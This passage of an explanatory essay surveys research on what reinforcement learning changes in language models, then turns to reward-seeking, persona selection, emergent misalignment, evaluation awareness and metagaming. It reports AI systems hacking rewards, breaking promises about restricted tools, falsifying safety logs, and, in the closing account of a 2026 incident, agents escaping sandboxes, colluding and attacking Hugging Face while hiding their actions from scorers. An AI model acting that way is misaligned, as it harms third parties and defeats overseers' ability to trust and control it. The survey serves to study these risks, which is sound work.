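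The base model tends to be uncertain at the positions where the base and trained models differ most, so those positions are fairly easy to find. Its uncertainty identified the 10% of positions with the largest differences with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.95. Choosing the right token at those positions is much harder, and in this experiment only the trained model could do it.

The hybrid is also relevant to the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found when they gave models many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, though the interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points, and its lead over the base model is not significant. Taking whole answers from the trained model 92% of the time and from the base model otherwise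 solved only 61.5%, so combining the models within each answer seems to matter.

Siyu Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the useful changes in token choice without losing as much variety. They don't claim that the base model could have found the extra solutions alone, since the trained model helped write them. Each hybrid attempt also runs two models at every token, so comparisons based on equal numbers of attempts don't use equal amounts of computation.

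### Sampling more probable answers

If RL mainly makes a base model's most probable answers more probable, it should be possible to get much of the gain without training, by changing how the model samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which draws whole answers from the distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

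where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model. With their usual setting of $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was three times as probable as another becomes $3^4 = 81$ times as probable. The ideal policy for a reward that measured nothing except an answer's typicality would have the same form. Power sampling can therefore raise accuracy only if correct answers tend to be the more probable ones.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer, while opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 20%. With $\alpha = 2$, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the openings, so their weights are $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$ and A has a 31% chance. Power sampling squares the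 probability of each full answer, so the weights are $0.4^2$ and $3 \times 0.2^2$ and A has a 57% chance.

There are too many possible answers to compute the probability of each, so Karan and Du approximate with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The sampler writes an answer in blocks. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and decides at random whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it is higher when the new version is more probable under the base model, after a correction for how readily the sampler proposes each version. With ten rewrites per block, the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

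On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Power sampling thus achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, but lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, which is two thirds of GRPO's gain. On HumanEval, power sampling (57.3%) did slightly better than GRPO (53.7%). Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO in the paper, on HumanEval with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive because GRPO on mathematics had made that model worse at coding than before training.

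Siyu Zhang and colleagues later tried power sampling on their own models and found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling or meaningfully beat always choosing the most probable token. The two studies' results also differ on variety. Karan and Du found that power sampling solved more MATH-500 problems than GRPO when given several attempts. In the later study, it solved 400 of the 500 problems within eight attempts, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

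Part of the discrepancy arises because ordinary sampling in the later study already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, so the measured gain from power sampling excluded any benefit of lowering the temperature to that level. The later study also allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,072 in the original, but kept the same 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, which may be too few for such long texts. On AIME, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A better sampler might improve the AIME result, so it is evidence against this version of the method but only weak evidence against the idea that RL sharpens the base model.

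The leak of MATH-500 into Qwen's training data could also have helped, since power sampling favours memorised text. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because Karan and Du also found gains on other tests and with Phi.

### Changing how an answer begins

Short openings can raise accuracy far more than the AIME experiment suggests. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Sophie Wang, Amil Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo 3's 7B base model begin each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for Ai2's RL-Zero version of the same model. Qwen3-14B rose from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma, matching a version trained by GRPO.

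The method for finding these cues doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The researchers listed 20 openings that the base model was already fairly likely to write. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, then chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often.

Longer answers don't fully explain the gain. The Olmo cue increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers about twice as long as those with the cue and scored below the base model without any cue. Timing also affects the score. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave scores of 69–71%, while inserting it in the third to sixth paragraph gave 23–30%, worse than leaving it out.

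The researchers then trained both models with RL (GRPO), which raised the probability of the cue from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. When the base and trained models read the same text, their next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens of the answer and only a little after that. The Olmo base model matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued from an opening written by the trained model. In these runs, RL seems to have worked largely by changing how answers begin.

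This is hard to reconcile with the AIME experiment, where "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain and the later tokens contributed more. The studies used different models, problems and training runs, and Sophie Wang and colleagues allowed answers of up to about 31,700 tokens. Small differences later in an answer can also add up. An average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token between two models totals 6 nats over 6,000 tokens, nearly as much as it took to move agreement from 0.1% to 96% in the muscle-and-fat example. Testing both kinds of intervention on the same models and problems would show how much of the disagreement remains.

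Sophie Wang's team also traced the cue to Olmo 3's midtraining data, where 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". To test whether this association gives the word its effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the midtraining. The model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", and on one factorisation problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data scored 37.2% with the same opening, close to the 38.3% for "Okay". It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts.

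"Okay" itself kept its effect even though the edited data no longer contained the word, perhaps because the cue had already worked to some extent before midtraining. But the probability that the model would write it unprompted had fallen to about 1 in 2 million. RL would hardly ever sample that opening, so it would have to find another way to improve the answers.

The chicken experiment is unusually strong causal evidence because only the data changed. It shows that a base model's ability to reason after a cue can come from reasoning traces that the developer added before RL. If RL-trained models wrote those traces, the base model's success would partly reflect RL on other models.

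The opening of a response also affects refusals. When the Olmo base model starts with "I'm sorry", it tends to refuse both harmless and harmful requests. Starting with "Okay" followed by a comma makes it refuse less and give more harmful answers to unsafe requests. The mathematics cue, with its full stop and blank line, makes refusals more selective. A change in refusals after RL could therefore come largely from the first few tokens.

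### Which internal features change?

A language model's word choices result from computation inside the model. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder (the kind of network Movva and colleagues used on preference data) to rebuild the activations from a few active features. They then name a feature by looking at the tokens where it is most active.

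In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO training on mathematics. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. They fitted one autoencoder to activations from all the checkpoints together, because training a separate one for each checkpoint would give a different set of features each time. They measured each feature's drift by subtracting its average activity before RL from its average activity at the last step.

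Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The changes were gradual. The largest drift at layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest at layers 6 and 13. Features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps became more active, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active.

Du's team could have underestimated the effect of RL because they measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Their autoencoder also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed other changes. Finding formatting in the second-to-last layer may be unsurprising, since the model is close to choosing its next token there.

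To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers steered the untrained model. At layer 27, they replaced its activations $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

where $S$ is the set of strengthened features, $d_f$ is the direction that the autoencoder assigned to feature $f$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The reward had required both a correct number and an approved format for the final answer, so they graded the results in two ways. Strict grading follows the reward, and lenient grading accepts the right answer in any format.

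| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering in random directions did not have this effect, and steering twice as strongly reduced strict accuracy to zero.

The paper's abstract reports that steering recovers "around 80%" of the performance gain from RL, but Du and colleagues don't explain how they calculated this. The strict scores in the table give 114%. The lenient scores are too close together for a meaningful percentage, since their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The gain from RL came mostly from formatting. If the trained model had used the required format 53.3% of the time but found the right answer no more often than before, its strict accuracy would have been $0.275 \times 0.533 \approx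 0.147$. That accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase from 0.050 to 0.175.

The experiment therefore shows that steering a few features can reproduce the formatting that RL taught this model. It isn't good evidence that steering can reproduce 80% of what RL does for reasoning. Xin and colleagues' format rewards had a similar effect on scores, and the steering result shows one way that effect can arise inside a model.

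Du and colleagues traced the apparent plateau in the first run to a falling learning rate. When they resumed training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and use of the required format reached 0.983. This looks like a real but modest improvement in problem-solving. If the test had 120 problems, as the fractions suggest, the model gave 13 more correct answers.

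They also found a set of features the models seem to need for arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the untrained model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote but faded in the untrained model. Holding them at a constant high level apparently can't replace whatever keeps them active in the trained model.

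Adding worked examples to the prompt also showed how much the model could already do before RL. The examples raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from RL, which reached 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

### New features, circuits and weights

Other studies report larger or more novel changes inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained separate copies of a model on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. It then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more closely tied to reasoning words in only one copy. It found 35 such features in the hard-problem copy, 5 in the easy-problem copy and 4 in the medium-problem copy, and describes some of the changes as qualitatively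 new.

A feature's score can rise even if the model had that feature from the start. The researchers fitted their autoencoder to the final activations of a model trained on all the problems and counted features whose link to reasoning words grew. The base model could already have had such a feature and used it less, or in other places.

More new features also didn't come with better reasoning. The model trained on hard problems scored 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% for the model trained on the full set. The few rewarded answers to hard problems sometimes came from shortcuts, such as writing only the final answer to a geometry problem, and training on them can strengthen the shortcuts. Some of the 35 features may reflect these shortcuts.

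Honglin Zhang, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked at connections instead of features. Each part of a language model adds its output to a running total that later parts read. The researchers treated each contribution from one part to a later one as a connection and estimated how much the loss would change without it:

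$$I(O,H) \approx -\langle \nabla_H L,\; O\rangle$$

Here $O$ is the earlier part's output, $H$ is the later part's total input, and $L$ measures how well the model predicts its own answer. The gradient lets researchers estimate the effect of every connection at once, without removing them one by one.

One study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. After GRPO or PPO, connections generally had a stronger effect, and the effect was spread more evenly among them. The pair trained with DPO showed weaker or inconsistent changes. One exception was DeepSeek-Math on a set of college problems, where the average strength fell slightly after GRPO at three of the four text lengths tested.

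The comparison with DPO is also weak. Only one pair used DPO and no other pair used the same starting model, so the difference could come from Qwen2.5 or from its training data. Honglin Zhang and colleagues included only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the questions where RL turned a wrong answer into a right one. The stronger connections may accompany better reasoning without causing it.

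Siyu Zhang's team cites Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who report that RL fine-tunes only small subnetworks of language models, leaving most weights unchanged. As with the borrowed tokens, a small share can still have a large effect, since even 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights. The number of changed weights also doesn't show whether the changes improve reasoning, formatting or the choice of opening.

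These results are compatible with the small drift that Du and colleagues found. Training can change few of a model's weights and leave most of its features at about the same average level, yet still change how information passes between its parts. The studies used different models and measured different things, so their figures can't confirm or refute one another.

### What small Qwen models can show

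Most of the detailed experiments used small Qwen models. Siyu Zhang's team tested openings and forced uses of "Wait" only on the 4-billion-parameter model, and its Llama experiments covered MATH-500 but not AIME. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but removing features gave clear results only in the smallest.

Results from one small model can disprove a general claim. The steering experiment shows that a large rise in a strictly graded score doesn't necessarily reflect much better reasoning, and the hybrid shows that a model can gain accuracy without losing all the variety that RL usually removes. But the percentages can't be applied to a commercial model, because they depend on how long training lasted, how hard the test was and what the starting model could already do, as the longer run and the worked examples showed.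 Qwen's training data is also unpublished, so nobody outside Alibaba can check whether "Alright" gets its effect from reasoning traces, as "Okay" does in Olmo.

These experiments used RL only on mathematics, mostly with rewards for correct answers, so they provide little evidence about why a chatbot flatters people. Researchers could run the token-replacement test on flattery with any two checkpoints from before and after a stage of preference training. If replacing the earlier model's first few tokens with the later model's made it flatter users as often as the later model does, that stage would mainly have changed how answers begin. If the flattery appeared only after many more tokens were replaced, researchers would need to look at choices throughout the answer.

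## Does reinforcement learning give models goals or select a character?

When a coding agent tampers with the tests that check its work, people often say that RL taught it to want reward. This is a stronger claim than saying that RL made flattery or long answers more common, because it attributes a goal to the model and so predicts what the model will do in situations unlike any in its training. Some researchers think instead that RL strengthens habits without creating any desire for reward, or that it brings out a character the model had already learned from text.

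### Pursuing reward

Some researchers expect training on reward to produce systems that pursue reward, or something that correlated with it during training. In one example, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research worry that language models will learn to pursue the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification.

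A reward-seeking model is hard to correct by further training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions, so it earns the same reward.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the reward's designers did not intend. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests, which it may do from habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model with a good grader might never hack.

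### Strengthening whatever came before

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that deep RL won't produce agents that primarily value their reward signal, because the signal's role is to change the agent's computations. Such an agent, which Turner calls a "reward optimizer", would reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

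A policy-gradient update uses the reward only to determine how the model's weights change, and the model need not receive the reward as input. If a coding model passes its tests, the update makes the approach it used more likely, whether it worked out what the user needed or guessed what the tests check.

On this account, RL could still produce a reward-seeking model, but only if thinking about the grader was already helping the model score well, because reward doesn't create that goal by itself.

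Turner added in 2023 that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with the argument and considers reward the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate the people in novels, speeches and forum threads, because it has to do so to predict the text. They propose that post-training then elicits and refines one such character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They work at Anthropic and credit the general idea to earlier writers, including janus.

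To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In an idealised form, this is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially gives 95% of the weight to a careful assistant and 5% to a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful assistant leaves in a security flaw 1% of the time and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. A single flawed answer then raises the weight on the malicious character to

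$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 72\%$$

In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RL, described earlier, training updates the answers to each prompt separately. In persona selection, the evidence is about a character who appears in every conversation, so what the model learns from code can affect its answers on any other subject.

### Where the predictions differ

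The table gives simplified predictions for three experiments. People who hold these views might qualify them.

| Experiment | Reward-seeking | Turner's account | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the model believes the grader rewards | The model follows the grader | It follows the grader if RL strengthened reasoning about graders | It follows the grader if the Assistant is a character who seeks approval |
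| Reward the same exploit, but permit it in the prompt | Misbehaviour spreads as before | The spread changes if permission changes the reasoning behind the exploit | Misbehaviour spreads less |
| Add stories about malicious AI to pretraining | Little change where graders reward good behaviour | Change if the stories affect what the model tries during RL | A more malicious Assistant |

### Permitting the exploit

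Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The models then said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to general misbehaviour. These models learned from example answers, so emergent misalignment doesn't require reinforcement learning.

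Changing the prompts can prevent broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the user explicitly asked for the same insecure code, and the resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and persona selection easily explains why it works. If the careful and malicious characters would both supply insecure code 90% of the time when asked, an insecure answer leaves the weight on the malicious character at 5%.

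Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to RL. Højmark and colleagues cite it among the evidence that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, and that inoculation prompting partly prevented this.

What a model learns to pursue must depend on what a rewarded exploit means in its context, as well as on the reward. Two training runs can reward the same exploit by the same amount, while only one has a prompt telling the model that the exploit is acceptable. If each rewarded exploit simply made the model seek reward more, both models should misbehave equally often elsewhere. But the model that was told the exploit was acceptable misbehaves less often in other situations.

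But the result doesn't establish persona selection. On Turner's account, the two runs could strengthen different reasoning, because following an instruction is different from getting around one. Højmark and colleagues offer an explanation based on reward-seeking, in which permission narrows the gap between what the developers intend and what the grader rewards, so the model gets less practice at pursuing reward against the developers' intentions.

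A simpler possibility is that the model learns to use exploits only when it has permission, and so behaves normally in tests where the permission is missing. Researchers could check this by putting an equally distinctive but irrelevant sentence in every training prompt. If misbehaviour then spread just as little, the experiment would give no reason to explain the result with a character. Højmark and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026) for evidence that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways.

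Measurements inside a model support persona selection more directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder on versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning. One feature, labelled the "toxic persona", had become more active, and strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model misbehaved. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Marks and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning steered the model towards a type of character it had already learned in pretraining. They warn that current tools may find features from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

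### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested reward-seeking itself. They didn't rely on stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 was told that the grader and the user preferred different code styles. It treated this as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

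The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages. They made two copies of each checkpoint. The first copy read that graders reward one feature, for instance a particular way of writing loops, while users prefer the opposite. The second copy read the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

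where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has feature $f$. The brackets show what the documents claim about the grader $G$ and about a rival authority $D$. If documents about loops merely brought loops to mind, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from an RL run that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader gap tended to grow as RL progressed, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it's unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents or at obeying authorities of any kind.

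In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
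|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make it more dishonest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty did change its behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they made promises and honesty more prominent in general.

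The researchers checked their measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. On one coding feature, this version favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also used SFT to train copies of gpt-oss-120b to each defer to a particular authority. In a test with short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to favour.

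That last check also means that, if SFT can make a model side with its grader, outsiders can't conclude from a large gap in a finished chatbot that RL caused it. The evidence for RL is that the gap grew across o3's checkpoints, but without a second run under a different reward, this doesn't show which rewards or tasks made it grow.

The result fits reward-seeking well, but Turner's account can also explain it. If thinking about the grader helped o3 score well, RL would have strengthened that thinking. The result still counts against a strong reading of Turner's essay, in which models trained by policy gradients would never come to care about reward. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model can meet the definition of reward-seeking without valuing reward for its own sake.

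Persona selection is also compatible with the result. Marks and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. The model then behaved as described. On this view, o3 learns something about the Assistant from documents about graders, perhaps that it is a character who cares about marks. But persona selection by itself doesn't predict that such a trait would grow during RL on tasks that test capabilities.

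### Thinking about tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or at least writes in its reasoning, that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes test environments built to catch covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

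The researchers tracked o3's remarks about being tested over the course of its capabilities-focused RL run. The share of alignment tests that the model recognised as alignment tests in its transcripts rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment environments. The share of capability tests that it took for alignment tests stayed at zero, so the increase was not just a habit of mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

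OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a broader category, metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and capability tests as o3's RL progressed.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test where the model had a motive to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The incentives in the test did matter. Remarks about evaluation rose during training in a test where the model learned that scoring too high would block its deployment, but not in a version where scoring too low would block it.

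The researchers found no sign of a villainous character. None of the transcripts they examined resembled the misaligned persona from the work on GPT-4o, and the model showed no misaligned behaviour on some of the questions used in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. Successful reward hacking was also very rare during that part of the run, so frequent rewards for cheating don't seem to explain the growth in metagaming. It could come from rewards for honest work, since a model that anticipates hidden tests will often write better code. OpenAI suggests that heavy RL on capable models might favour metagaming because it is broadly useful for scoring well.

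More metagaming did not always mean worse behaviour. When o3 had to give a safety board a copy of its earlier survey answers, how often it falsified them fluctuated during RL but ended close to where it began.

Later training changed the results again, in different directions on different tests. Between the late RL checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Someone who studied only the released model could easily attribute effects of the later stages to capabilities-focused RL.

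OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in newer RL runs as well. Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. Anthropic also reports that during training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

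### Text about AI

RL can strengthen reasoning about graders only if the model already produces some. A model whose pretraining data covers AI training, safety tests and reward hacking has plenty of material for such reasoning. The data also includes science fiction in which computers turn against people.

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its reasoning for it with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, a goal that many thought experiments give to a dangerous AI. Claude's training is very unlikely to have included a reward that favoured paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from text it was trained on.

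The opening words of the example already implied that Claude had a secret goal, and the model supplied a familiar one, so the example doesn't show that Claude had such a goal. But Marks and colleagues don't mention any similar prompting when they report that assistants early in post-training sometimes talk about taking over the world to make paperclips.

They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the share of pretraining data that described AI systems behaving badly and found that the finished assistant behaved worse. More descriptions of AI behaving well made it behave better. If the later training was the same, rewards can't explain the difference. The synthetic documents about graders had a comparable effect on o3, whose late checkpoint became far more honest when the documents described its grader as rewarding honesty.

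Developers have begun to act on this idea. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to training data, and Anthropic has trained models on such material in a separate midtraining stage. OpenAI now includes more examples of agents behaving safely early in training, and filters out synthetic text that might introduce misaligned behaviour.

Earlier training and RL can both contribute to the same behaviour. During o3's RL run, the share of transcripts showing awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier training has to explain the initial 2%, and RL the increase.

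### How much does the character explain?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that plays the character for its own purposes and might one day stop.

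They also describe a possibility between these two, in which a simple mechanism chooses between characters. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it. Someone who studied only the personality of each character would miss this aim, which came from the reward.

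One of their experiments counts against the view that a trained chatbot only simulates characters. They wrote a user's message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get an easy probability problem if a coin landed heads, or have to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue from there. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, including some with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that Claude would prefer, while the base model was usually close to 50–50.

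The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text other than the Assistant's own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, but accept that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

The persona account could become less accurate as models are trained with more RL. RL alone can train a network with random initial weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character from pretraining. Marks and colleagues suggest that language models have so far relied on characters because post-training may teach them little that is fundamentally new, and because reusing a character is an easy way to meet most post-training objectives.

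They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up RL. The second might fail if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. But each generation of models is trained on text about earlier chatbots, which gives it a richer AI character to draw on. They have the impression that the persona account did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

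The persona selection account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8 because it is trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be true, but an odd correlation in the fine-tuning data, of the kind Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3, would explain the same error without any character. The account's predictions about how training on one task will affect another are easier to refute, so the experiments on permission and pretraining text are better tests of it.

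### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Two investigations published in August contain a lot of evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but much less about which part of their training was responsible, so they don't establish that RL taught the agents to want a high score at any cost.

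METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It worked with a member of Redwood Research's staff and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository. About 700 joined the attack.

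METR says that many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions. Even with the agents' reasoning available, the two organisations give slightly different accounts of what the agents were after.

The agents' interest in the scorer looks like reward-seeking. They researched ways to make their transcripts look legitimate because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. In the cases METR saw, the agents always targeted the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

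Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, which an agent that cared only about its own score shouldn't do. METR found that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". But many of these volunteers had little to lose. Some had already seen the answer by illegitimate means and thought that this disqualified them, and the agents that recruited them used the same argument.

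METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. It also couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents tried to disguise their actions but not their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests the agents may have learned during RL that graders ignore reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. They may also have got the idea from the published paper on ExploitGym or from general knowledge. The transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

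OpenAI's technical report describes how its researchers searched past RL training runs and found episodes in which agents had earned reward in ways nobody intended. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, found a way to access the original and submitted a copy. The copy passed, so the training update reinforced what the agent had done.

OpenAI also found that both cheating and probing the surrounding infrastructure became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that this began as a side effect of training with an official tool for collaboration. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it had trained the research model to advance capabilities including persistence and working with other agents.

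These findings make RL a likely cause of the cheating, because cheating earned reward and became more frequent. But they don't show how often the model would have cheated if cheating had earned no reward. A model that is getting better at programming will find more loopholes, whether or not it earns reward for using them. Cheating could also have increased because the tasks changed, or because rewards for legitimate work made the model more persistent in general.

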